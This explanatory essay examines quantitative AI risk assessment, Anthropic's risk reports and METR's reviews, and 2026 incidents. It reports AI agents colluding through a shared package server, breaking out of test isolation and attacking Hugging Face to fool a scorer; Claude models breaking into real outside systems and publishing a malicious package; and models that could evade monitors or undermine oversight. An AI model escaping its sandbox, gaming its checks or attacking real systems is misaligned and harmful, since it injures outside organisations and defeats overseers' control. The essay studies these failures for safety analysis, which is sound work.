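Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions. They published the figures so that others could point to the specific numbers they think are wrong. If two specialists instead describe a risk only as "significant", they may not notice that one means twice the current damage and the other means a hundred times.

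In its post *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI relies heavily on the history of nuclear power to argue for its method. For years, the safety argument for reactors was that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966, experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators had to show that such accidents were sufficiently unlikely. In 1975, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic attempt to calculate the probabilities of such accidents. The report drew fierce criticism, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979.

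The method remained in use and is now central to nuclear regulation. The commission has set a limit of one case of core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. SaferAI argues that AI regulators could eventually use numerical estimates to set limits on harm itself, whereas today's safety frameworks set them on what a model can do. A capability threshold also doesn't show how much a safeguard helps. In the invented example, if safeguards kept 90% of attackers from using the AI, and those attackers were otherwise like the rest, the added harm would fall from $35 million to about $3.5 million.

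WASH-1400 also found that much of the risk came from apparently minor events rather than the large failures regulators had concentrated on. Four years later, the Three Mile Island accident developed from such events. This is SaferAI's best evidence, but it supports listing accident sequences more than estimating their probabilities, and experts continued to dispute those estimates. A team could get much of this benefit by diagramming the sequences without assigning probabilities.

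The usual objection to such models is false precision, meaning that a calculated figure looks more reliable than the guesses behind it. In the comments on SaferAI's post, a critic whom the authors address as Fabien doubts that multiplying many small estimates gives a better total than showing experts the AI model and asking how much damage they expect. The models treat the number of attacks as separate from the profit per attack, but criminals would attack far more often if profits rose. Defenders would also spend more if their losses grew, and a government might step in before the damage became extreme. Unlike a fixed formula, an expert who estimates the total directly can take these responses into account.

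SaferAI replies that its experts found narrow questions easier to answer, and that people asked for an overall estimate may be imagining different attacks without realising it. It cites a textbook that points to three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in which dividing a question into parts improved the estimates. But SaferAI admits it doesn't know whether the improvement remains when it recombines the parts.

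Fabien's best argument is that if experts agree about every step but not about the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. In that case, the organisers' formula hides the most important uncertainty, because it combines the steps in the same way for everyone. SaferAI's answer, that the experts may simply have understood the broad question differently, is plausible but untested. An easy test would be to show the experts the calculated total and ask whether they believe it.

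Fabien supports asking experts to explain their predictions, with rough models if that helps. The two sides mainly disagree about whether the formula or the expert should determine the final total. For the ransomware models, Fabien seems to be right for now, because the formula leaves out reactions that could easily make the answer several times higher or lower. The models are still useful for identifying which step deserves a better test.

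### How to find out who is right

The most direct test would be to ask one group of specialists to estimate next year's total damage from a common kind of attack, and another group to estimate components such as the number of attackers and their success rates. At the end of the year, researchers could see which method came closer. Repeating this for twenty or thirty kinds of attack would show whether one approach was consistently better. SaferAI's researchers say they would like to use both approaches but have lacked the time and money.

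Researchers can also compare the models' predictions with real losses. In SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers will know they need to review a model if it predicts a tenfold rise in damage and nothing close to that occurs. A vaguer forecast of "significant" harm is much harder to prove wrong. But analysts might not notice if cybercrime damage only doubled, because the current figure could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. They would do better to track something easier to count, such as ransom payments that can be traced through cryptocurrency records.

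Researchers can measure some steps without waiting for crimes to occur. In May 2026, RAND, a US research organisation, published a study of how much AI helps people with offensive cyber tasks (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). Researchers could compare the results of such studies with the experts' estimates for the same steps. If the experts were far off on these steps, there would be little reason to trust their estimates for the rest.

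Another check would be to have two teams model the same threat without seeing each other's work. The method would be reliable enough for many decisions if their totals differed by a factor of two, but a hundredfold difference would mean that the total depended mainly on who built the model.

These tests all work best for attacks that happen often. A method that predicts ransomware losses well could still fail for an engineered pandemic, where there are no past attacks to use as a baseline and there may be only one capable attacker, or none. For such threats, a numerical model can show which assumptions matter most, but its overall risk estimate will depend on guesses that nobody can check and on whether the analysts have thought of the way the disaster would happen.

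## Company risk reports and how they reach a rating

In a risk report, a company reaches a rating such as "low" by starting from threat models, then considering what its AI models can do, how they behave and which safeguards surround them. A test result can't support a rating on its own, because two models with the same score on a biology test pose different risks if only one has filters that block dangerous answers.

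Anthropic has published the fullest series of these reports. Each of its system cards describes a new model, mainly its abilities. Its February 2026 risk report covers all the company's models together, including those that only employees use, and rates each danger overall, taking safeguards and security into account. For example, it gives Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Claude Sonnet 4 the same rating for known chemical and biological weapons. Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry but strong protections, while Sonnet 4 had weaker protections and noticeably weaker abilities.

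OpenAI covers similar topics in its public system cards and in the Capabilities Reports and Safeguards Reports that its staff write before a release. These documents deal with one model at a time and lead to a decision about thresholds and safeguards instead of a rating for the whole company. Google, Meta and OpenAI also joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR itself assessed misalignment risks from AI agents working inside the companies.

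### From a pilot to four ratings

Anthropic began with a pilot report in October 2025, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for duties that the company's policy might later impose. They assessed misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend, and concluded that the company's models posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

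*Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes a six-month pilot that needed information from hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report on nine possible routes to catastrophe. Arguments that an AI model is safe traditionally rely on one of three claims: that the model can't do serious harm, that it isn't inclined to, or that people would stop it. Bowman found this approach inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. An argument about such a model has to combine incomplete evidence for all three claims.

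Anthropic's own Stress-Testing Team and METR reviewed the pilot. Anthropic gave them the passages it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were justified (Anthropic, 2025).

The February 2026 report extended the exercise from one danger to four:

| Danger | Main reasons for the rating | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by AI models | Opus 4.6 appears to have no dangerous, consistent goals and can't deceive well enough to invalidate the evidence | Very low but not negligible |
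| Automated research | Opus 4.6 is far from able to do all the work of researchers | Very low |
| Known chemical and biological weapons | Filters, user vetting and other protections on the most capable models | Very low but not negligible |
| New chemical and biological weapons | Opus 4.6 can't yet give enough help to either experts or novices | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Similar ratings can have very different justifications. The rating for automated research depended on something the model couldn't do, so it would no longer hold once models improved enough. The rating for known weapons depended on filters that had to keep working. The sabotage rating depended heavily on the model's goals, which nobody can observe directly.

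Anthropic supported its sabotage rating with four connected claims. First, experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect dangerous goals. Second, an alignment assessment, which tested and investigated the model's behaviour, found no such goals. Third, the model probably couldn't have undermined that assessment. Fourth, it had only a limited ability to reason without writing its reasoning down or to carry out long projects. The third and fourth claims support the second, because the assessment would be weak evidence if the model could have faked the results.

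The company used the ratings to argue that its continued development of AI passed a "societal cost-benefit test", since the risks were low and its position let it do useful things such as informing the public about AI. In April it published a separate *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for its next major model, Mythos Preview.

### The August formula

Anthropic published its second full report on August 14, 2026. The 186-page document describes the situation as of July 15. Its misalignment chapter focuses on two models, Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal model called Model 2. Axios reported that employees used both heavily for coding, agentic work and data generation.

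Anthropic set out the misalignment argument more formally than before. It defined the total risk as the expected catastrophic harm from misalignment that safeguards fail to prevent, and divided it into three parts:

total risk = listed pathways + unlisted pathways + engineered misalignment

The listed pathways are eight ways in which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. In two, the model weakens safety research by withholding effort or actively interfering. In another two, it helps future misaligned models by putting hidden flaws in code or corrupting training data. In two more, it operates without authorisation, either outside the company or on its internal systems. In the last two, it undermines research at other AI developers or decisions in major governments. The unlisted pathways are all the others that could arise without anyone intending them. Engineered misalignment is misalignment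 that a person or another AI model introduces on purpose.

Anthropic then divided the risk from the listed pathways by kind of misalignment. Some kinds are already known. Unknown kinds could be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of situations, or context-dependent, appearing only in situations narrow enough for testers to miss. For each kind,

risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of that harm left unmitigated

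The company gave no numbers. It argued for these levels instead:

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm if it does | Share left unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, combined with harm | Low, combined with chance | Low |

The missing rating matters a good deal, because a very low probability is reassuring only if the possible harm isn't correspondingly large.

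### What Anthropic measured and what it judged

Staff have seen models misbehave in tests and in use, which is the basis for the "high" in the table. The low expected harm from known misalignment is also based partly on observation. Anthropic says that models mostly misbehaved while trying to do well at their assigned tasks, and that nothing catastrophic followed. But the low estimate also relies on a judgement that the next case will resemble the earlier ones.

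Anthropic had several kinds of indirect evidence against unknown pervasive misalignment in its new models. Earlier models with similar training hadn't shown it. In experiments where researchers deliberately trained models to be misaligned, the behaviour was easy to notice. The company also thought its training process was unlikely to have produced such misalignment without visible signs, and its alignment assessment of the new models found none. The experiments and the assessment are measurements, but using the experiments as evidence requires judging whether a deliberately misaligned model resembles one that became misaligned by accident. Anthropic considered the experimental evidence relatively weak, and said it had become less confident in that evidence after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

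The argument about context-dependent misalignment uses the same kinds of evidence, but that evidence is less informative because the behaviour would appear less often. Anthropic added a rule of thumb that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do so. Mowshowitz agreed with the conclusion for now but thought the argument amounted to little more than the company's experience.

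The share of harm left unmitigated depends on a chain of four steps. A model trying to cause harm would probably need many attempts, some of these would happen where Anthropic monitors its models, the monitoring would catch at least one, and staff would respond in time. The number of attempts matters because each monitored attempt is another chance for even a weak monitor to detect the model. If a monitor has a 10% chance of catching each attempt, its chance of catching at least one of 30 is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. This assumes that the attempts are independent, but a monitor that misses one attempt may well miss others like it.

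Anthropic tests its monitors, so it has some measurements for the third step. The other steps rest more on judgement, and the uncertainty accumulates. If each of the four steps were 90% likely once the previous one had happened, all four would happen only about 66% of the time. Mowshowitz also doubts that staff would recognise the important case, because they already see and tolerate some misbehaviour.

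The other two terms of the formula depend even more on judgement. Anthropic considers unlisted pathways a low risk because its staff tried to think of every serious one. It also considers engineered misalignment a low risk, because the misalignment would be hard to introduce unnoticed and few people would want to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz replies that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose and cause much more damage than they intended.

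Most of these judgements depend on what Anthropic calls Claim 1, that its models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the company's oversight. If the models had such abilities, an alignment assessment that found no problems and a monitoring system that raised no alarms would both be much less informative, and Anthropic acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail.

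This makes it risky to treat the terms as separate. If Claim 1 has a 5% chance of being false, and the expected harm would then be 100 times as high, that 5% chance accounts for most of the total expected harm. Ord and colleagues proposed a similar calculation for particle accelerators.

Mowshowitz calls the formula an accounting identity, meaning that it is true by definition. Nobody knows how to measure most of its terms. It is still useful because a critic can point to the term that seems wrong, such as the missing harm estimate, instead of arguing about the overall rating. But the terms are given in words, so readers can't calculate whether "high" times "low" times "low" comes to "low" or "very low".

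### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic concluded that the risk from the listed pathways was very low, but it still raised its overall misalignment rating to "low". It cited "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic added that its arguments "likely still support" the earlier rating. Senior people at the company had argued on both sides. In a later assessment of its Claude Fable 5.1 model, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" and again attributed the increase to greater uncertainty.

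Raising the rating was reasonable even if Anthropic still thought a lower estimate of the risk might be right, because greater uncertainty can itself raise expected harm. If analysts who were sure that the chance of a catastrophe was 1 in 1,000,000 come to think it could equally well be 1 in 10,000, their average estimate rises to about 1 in 20,000, which is about 50 times higher. The incidents were also new evidence about how well the company understood its models, although The Next Web described the increase as a response to uncertainty and not to new evidence.

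A "very low" rating would also have been hard to defend for a simpler reason. Anthropic rated the risk from engineered misalignment alone as "low", and the total risk can't be smaller than one of its parts. Mowshowitz points out that this makes the overall rating at least "low", whatever the company concluded about the eight pathways.

He also notes that Anthropic has no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and says he would be inclined to choose "medium". Without one, he and Anthropic could agree on the probability and still choose different ratings.

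The chapter on weapons gives a rare indication of the numbers involved. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the chance that a given group attempts to make a new weapon far worse than COVID-19 at 1% to 10%. It gave the same range for the chance that an attempt succeeds, and 5% to 20% per decade for the chance that somebody then uses the weapon or lets it escape. It treated 1 in 50 per decade as near the high end of estimates for the whole sequence, with others as low as 1 in 20,000. Multiplying the three ranges gives exactly these two figures if there are ten such groups:

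- High end: 10 × 0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02, or 1 in 50
- Low end: 10 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005, or 1 in 20,000

The two ends differ by a factor of 400. Anthropic expects such a weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. By the lowest estimate it has quoted, that would mean about 70 million deaths. The expected toll would then be about 140,000 deaths a year at the high end and 350 at the low end. If "low" covers this whole range, it gives readers very little information. Mowshowitz thinks even the high end is too low, particularly the estimated chance of an accidental release.

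Anthropic also revised its February rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had called the risk very low, but now says it was low at the time, because it has since discovered that some contractors used its models without biological filters for eleven months. When it wrote the February report, Anthropic hadn't considered the systems those contractors used as a source of risk. A rating based on safeguards can therefore be wrong when published even if every test of the model is accurate.

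### A survey of 16 employees

By February, Anthropic's evidence had become weakest on the danger of automated research. Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed it met the threshold.

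METR explained in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the most sceptical answer available to employees was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who thought the chance was 45% and one who thought it was 0.1% would both have chosen it, so even a unanimous result couldn't have shown that the chance was very low.

Five of the 16 employees initially gave a different answer from the rest, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they had meant. METR had no reason to think the company pressed them hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. People may also be less willing to give an alarming answer in a conversation than in a survey. Since Anthropic followed up only on the alarming answers, the process could lower the number of employees counted as seeing a danger, but not raise it.

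The survey's wording could also have influenced the answers. Its introduction described the survey as a main input on "ruling out or in" the level at which stronger safeguards would apply. The main question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR thought it plausible that this framing made employees underestimate the model. Based on its own experiments on AI and programmers' productivity, METR also doubted that people can accurately judge how AI affects their work.

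METR considered the small sample a lesser problem. If the 16 respondents had been a random sample of the company's researchers and had all said no, as many as 17% of its researchers could still have disagreed, by the exact version of the rule of three. But asking 1,000 people the same question would still not have distinguished 45% from 0.1%.

METR's original review also found a mistake in the reported result. One of the five employees never directly said the model fell short of the threshold, and Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". It had also said publicly that the five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. METR said an accurate summary would report 15 answers below 50% after the follow-up and one person who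 didn't answer directly. It expected Anthropic to correct this and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools, so it dropped both points from an updated version of the review.

METR's broader criticism concerned the threat model. Anthropic had argued that the risk was low because Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research. METR objected that progress could still speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction. It also objected that Anthropic had used AI research as an early warning for other fields without explaining why automation would become dangerous in AI research first.

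METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had substantially automated a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. A risk report's rating can therefore be correct even if the company didn't have good grounds for it when it published the report.

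### Automated research in August

By August Anthropic had a new and more concrete test, CoBench, which measures whether a model can find the root cause of problems that the company's staff have already solved. Anthropic thinks a score of about 85% would correspond to a model that could fully replace its research staff. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. This improves on the survey because the scores can be compared with a stated level, although choosing 85% was a judgement. The comparison between models is a little unfair to Mythos Preview because Anthropic left out the tasks that this model could reliably do.

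Anthropic's formal threshold is met if automation has doubled the rate at which AI improves, compared with the rate before AI was helping. The company treats a doubling as an early warning because the danger it worries about most is a runaway process that increases effective resources at least a thousandfold within a year. In August it said that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It rated the risk as low, up from very low in February, with less confidence than before.

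With access this time to a private version of the report and extensive other data, METR again accepted the overall rating in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. But METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the early-warning threshold by July 15.

If METR is right, Anthropic may be late in preparing for the next stage, even if it is correct that the immediate risk is low. It planned to have several safeguards in place by the time its models reached this threshold, including much stronger security and a complete, searchable record of its AI development. Mowshowitz says the August report shows only marginal progress towards these goals.

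### Not having seen misconduct

Much of Anthropic's argument about misalignment relies on its staff not having seen misconduct by its models. As with a red team that finds nothing, this is strong evidence only if staff would probably have noticed misconduct, so the argument depends heavily on Claim 1.

Recent incidents suggest that Anthropic can miss serious misbehaviour for months. The office of US Representative Casar noted in a letter to the company that an incident in April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) then reported an earlier case, from January, that the company's first search had missed and staff found only in August.

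In the January incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic didn't know about this when it rated Opus 4.6 in February and argued that the model was unlikely to commit sabotage. The rating may still have been correct, because a break-in during a badly configured test is different from a deliberate attempt to sabotage an AI company. But Anthropic made it without one of the most relevant facts about the model's behaviour.

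Outside reviewers rely on the same kind of evidence. METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's separate sabotage report on Opus 4.6 that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it considered several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That is sensible evidence about a released model, but it isn't available for Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to release and hadn't put through its full set of pre-release tests.

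Anthropic has since run a much wider search. It scanned about 481 million records of model activity for signs of internet access and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked worth checking. The search found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Because finding the known incidents shows that the search can detect such incidents, finding no others as serious is stronger evidence than not having noticed any. It is much weaker evidence about misbehaviour that doesn't involve the internet.

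Anthropic's staff and monitors read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, but this evidence has also become less reliable. Anthropic disclosed that it had accidentally made this reasoning visible during the scoring of some training exercises, including about 5.1% of those for Mythos Preview and 2.7% of those for Mythos 5. A model scored in this way may learn to write reasoning that looks good, so harmless-looking reasoning is weaker evidence of harmless intentions. The company believes the error made Mythos Preview's reasoning substantially less useful for monitoring.

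### Changing the thresholds

Anthropic has also reworded the thresholds it uses to judge its models. Its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but since May 2026 it has applied to one that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. According to The Next Web, Anthropic says its models may give such attackers significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. Anthropic thus comes very close to conceding that they might have met the old one.

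Anthropic says it made the change so that the threshold would better match the danger it is concerned about. This is a fair reason in principle, because a company that could never correct a badly written threshold would have an incentive to write only vague ones. The April change to the threshold for automated research did clarify it. Readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean that individual researchers were twice as productive, and Anthropic made clear that it meant progress in AI capabilities overall.

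The weapons change is harder to accept because it narrowed the threshold just as models were approaching it. Mowshowitz expects AI companies to rewrite a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act cautiously when a model seems dangerous but hasn't technically crossed one. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made these decisions well. But the threshold was set in advance so that decisions wouldn't depend on the company's judgement under commercial pressure. Anthropic could report, for at least one cycle, whether each model crosses the old threshold as well as the new one, and still be free to correct mistakes.

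### A company judging itself

Anthropic pays for the research, chooses the evidence, sets the rating and profits if the rating lets it continue. It has tried to compensate for this conflict of interest in several ways. In an unusual step, it gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft misalignment chapter misrepresented or left out anything the company knew.

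The review took 24 minutes. In its written assessment, Claude described the chapter as candid and largely faithful, but criticised one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". A system for keeping certain material out of the training data had failed repeatedly, and some of the company's tests had leaked into that data. Claude also objected that Anthropic had entirely removed an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, when it could have published a less detailed version. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but left the chapter largely unchanged. It said that addressing the first two in more detail would have been worthwhile if there had been more time.

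This kind of check requires few resources, and it gave the public information they wouldn't otherwise have had. It isn't independent, because the reviewer was one of the models under assessment. If Mythos 5 had the hidden abilities that Claim 1 rules out, its review would be among the least trustworthy evidence in the document.

METR is a more credible check, although Anthropic has controlled the terms. Anthropic could veto publication of the February review of automated research, and METR said it wanted future agreements to limit the company to removing sensitive information. Anthropic kept a veto over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The three METR reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August report and called their review relatively lightweight. With that access, reviewers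 can test whether the report's conclusions follow from its stated evidence but can't find out what Anthropic left out. Anthropic requested no redactions, and the reviewers say they didn't change any of their conclusions during the company's publication review.

The terms for the November review were better. Anthropic could remove non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed it and whether any finding depended significantly on it. METR's greater access may help explain why it could question whether the models had crossed the early-warning threshold, as well as Anthropic's reasoning that they hadn't.

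Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to request an outside review of a risk report. It hadn't used that power when the August report appeared. Such a request would be valuable because the trust, rather than the executives responsible for the report, would decide that a review was needed.

Anthropic raised two of its ratings, corrected an earlier one and disclosed several embarrassing errors, which is some evidence that it doesn't simply write whatever suits it. Mowshowitz disputes many of the company's arguments but was moderately reassured, because he had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to reveal them all. His reassurance depends on the published errors being representative of the unpublished ones, which only someone with full access could check.

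Even a thorough outside review may come too late to affect a decision. METR published its findings on automated research almost four months after July 15, the date the ratings applied to. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5, which came out after the period the report covered.

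## Incidents and near misses

Staff can also learn about catastrophic risk from failures that did only limited harm. A precursor is an event that shares some of the steps of a possible catastrophe. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several in 2026. Nuclear regulators have a method for working out how close a precursor came to disaster.

### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only about 9% of full power, and they found the open valve in time. In March 1979 almost the same thing happened at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, but that reactor was close to full power and about half its core melted. Engineers had recognised the danger after the first event, but their warning never reached the operators at Three Mile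 Island.

That year the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a programme to look for precursors systematically. Its analysts take an event that happened, list the barriers that would still have had to fail before the reactor core suffered damage, and estimate the chance that all of them would have failed:

P(disaster | event) = P(b₁ fails | event) × P(b₂ fails | event, b₁ failed) × …

Here b₁ and b₂ are the remaining barriers. Suppose a plant loses its outside power supply and the backup generators start normally. If there was a 1-in-500 chance that they would all fail, and a 1-in-10 chance that operators wouldn't restore power in time if they did, the event had a 1-in-5,000 chance of ending in core damage. The commission counts any event with at least a one-in-a-million chance of core damage as a precursor. Ten events like this in a year would suggest an accident about once in 500 years,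 a rate too low to estimate by waiting for accidents.

Analysts also use the method when a barrier was out of order but no emergency tested it. If a generator was broken for a month, they estimate how likely an emergency was that month and what else would have contained it.

The probabilities are conditional because barriers can share a weakness. Two generators that each fail once in 20 starts would both fail once in 400 if the failures were independent. If they run on the same contaminated fuel, they could both fail nearly once in 20.

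Nuclear analysts can estimate how often a generator fails from records of thousands of test starts. AI companies have no comparable records, so in the cases below, the list of barriers is much more reliable than any probability calculated from it.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models on ExploitGym, a set of exercises in which a model must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a secret code as proof. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never meant to release. Tens of thousands of agents, or copies of the models working with software tools, attempted the exercises. Each agent was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet, but all could reach one internal server that supplied software packages.

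According to its technical report, OpenAI had considered the risk of uncontrolled outside connections and used the package server partly to reduce it. The company had assumed that the server would withstand the agents and that agents in separate environments would work separately. Its Preparedness Framework offered little extra protection, because OpenAI required safeguards during development only for models rated Critical and had not yet given any model that rating.

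Agents found a way to leave each other messages on the package server. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted about 1,200 agents that used this message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Between July 11 and 13, they gained administrator-level control over part of its production systems and copied private code.

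Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. In OpenAI's own tests, no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these accounted for 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the secret codes without solving the exercises. But they expected the automated scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they looked for ways to fool it. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check on how the codes were obtained.

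OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
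| July 5 | After the package server crashed, staff found that agents had taken administrator control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server, blocked the known routes and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face on July 20 |

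OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents nine days after it began and 55 days after agents first reached the internet through the package server. According to Fortune (2026), the company didn't know about the attack while it was happening. The alert on July 19 was about agents taking over parts of OpenAI's own research systems, not about Hugging Face. Staff then found Hugging Face credentials among the files they had preserved.

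Precursor analysis involves identifying what kept this incident from becoming much worse. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and replaced some of the stolen credentials. The agents proposed a change to its private code, but the change never went into use. Many agents' runs ended at once on July 12, and METR doesn't know why. The most important limit on the harm was that the agents were trying to pass a test.

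A similar event would end in catastrophe only if the agents had a more destructive aim, nobody could stop them in time, and they reached systems on which very many people depend. If, for illustration, the chances of these were 1 in 100, 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, it would have a 1 in 20,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. If they were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 50 and 1 in 100, the chance would be 1 in 5 million. No record of past events would show which set of figures is closer to the truth.

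The agents' aim is the hardest of these to estimate. OpenAI found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The agents also influenced each other. METR describes some that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Most of the 700 agents shared the same training and were reading the same messages, so it would be a mistake to count them as 700 separate chances for one to raise the alarm.

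METR's investigation is strong evidence about what the agents did in that one week. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their remit did not cover the earlier training incidents or OpenAI's own response. Most public information about the missed warnings therefore comes from OpenAI, which accepts that some of them could have led it to act sooner.

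### Claude models in real systems

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review the company began after OpenAI disclosed the break-in. The review covered 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day. In each, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems during a hacking exercise.

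The exercises came from Irregular, the security company that also tested Astra. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. Nobody had checked the connection carefully enough before the tests or watched the runs as they happened.

Staff found the fourth incident, from January, while collecting transcripts for METR. It had gone unnoticed for about seven months, compared with about three for the earliest of the others. Of the three affected organisations in the first disclosure, Anthropic had reached two by the end of July, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Rep. Casar's office wrote in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught these incidents.

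In the most serious case, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. The repository's automatic defences then removed the package, so an organisation that had no part in the test helped limit the harm.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the models had been told that nothing was real. In its September assessment, it withdrew much of this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they had written. It now thought the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

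The change came partly from an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers restarted the models from points in the middle of an incident, sometimes changed the evidence they saw, and watched what they did next. Nuclear engineers can't do this with their own incidents. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model more often acknowledged that it might do harm, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

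The reruns also showed how much the original outcome depended on luck. The internal research model had stopped its attack after identifying its target as real, which Anthropic at first found encouraging. In most of the reruns, it continued the attack. An analyst who looked only at the original event would have counted the model's stopping as an effective barrier, even though it would usually have failed.

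Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. These figures may not reflect real behaviour, because the newer models did harm only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The researchers then checked which safeguards would have caught the original incidents. New monitors that can block a model's actions as it works caught this kind of behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. If a model does something harmful in 30% of runs and a monitor misses 10% of such cases, harmful behaviour would go undetected in 3% of runs, provided the two failures are independent. If the same reasoning misleads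 both the model and the monitor, the figure could be close to 30%.

Anthropic had already reported milder forms of the same behaviour in its system cards before these incidents, but its pre-release tests had not indicated anything this severe. It had never run a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and that could not be solved within the permitted targets. It has since added one. It has also signed an agreement giving METR at least eight weeks and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which are considerably better terms than METR had at OpenAI.

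### Eleven months without biological filters

From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters meant to stop Claude models from helping with biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

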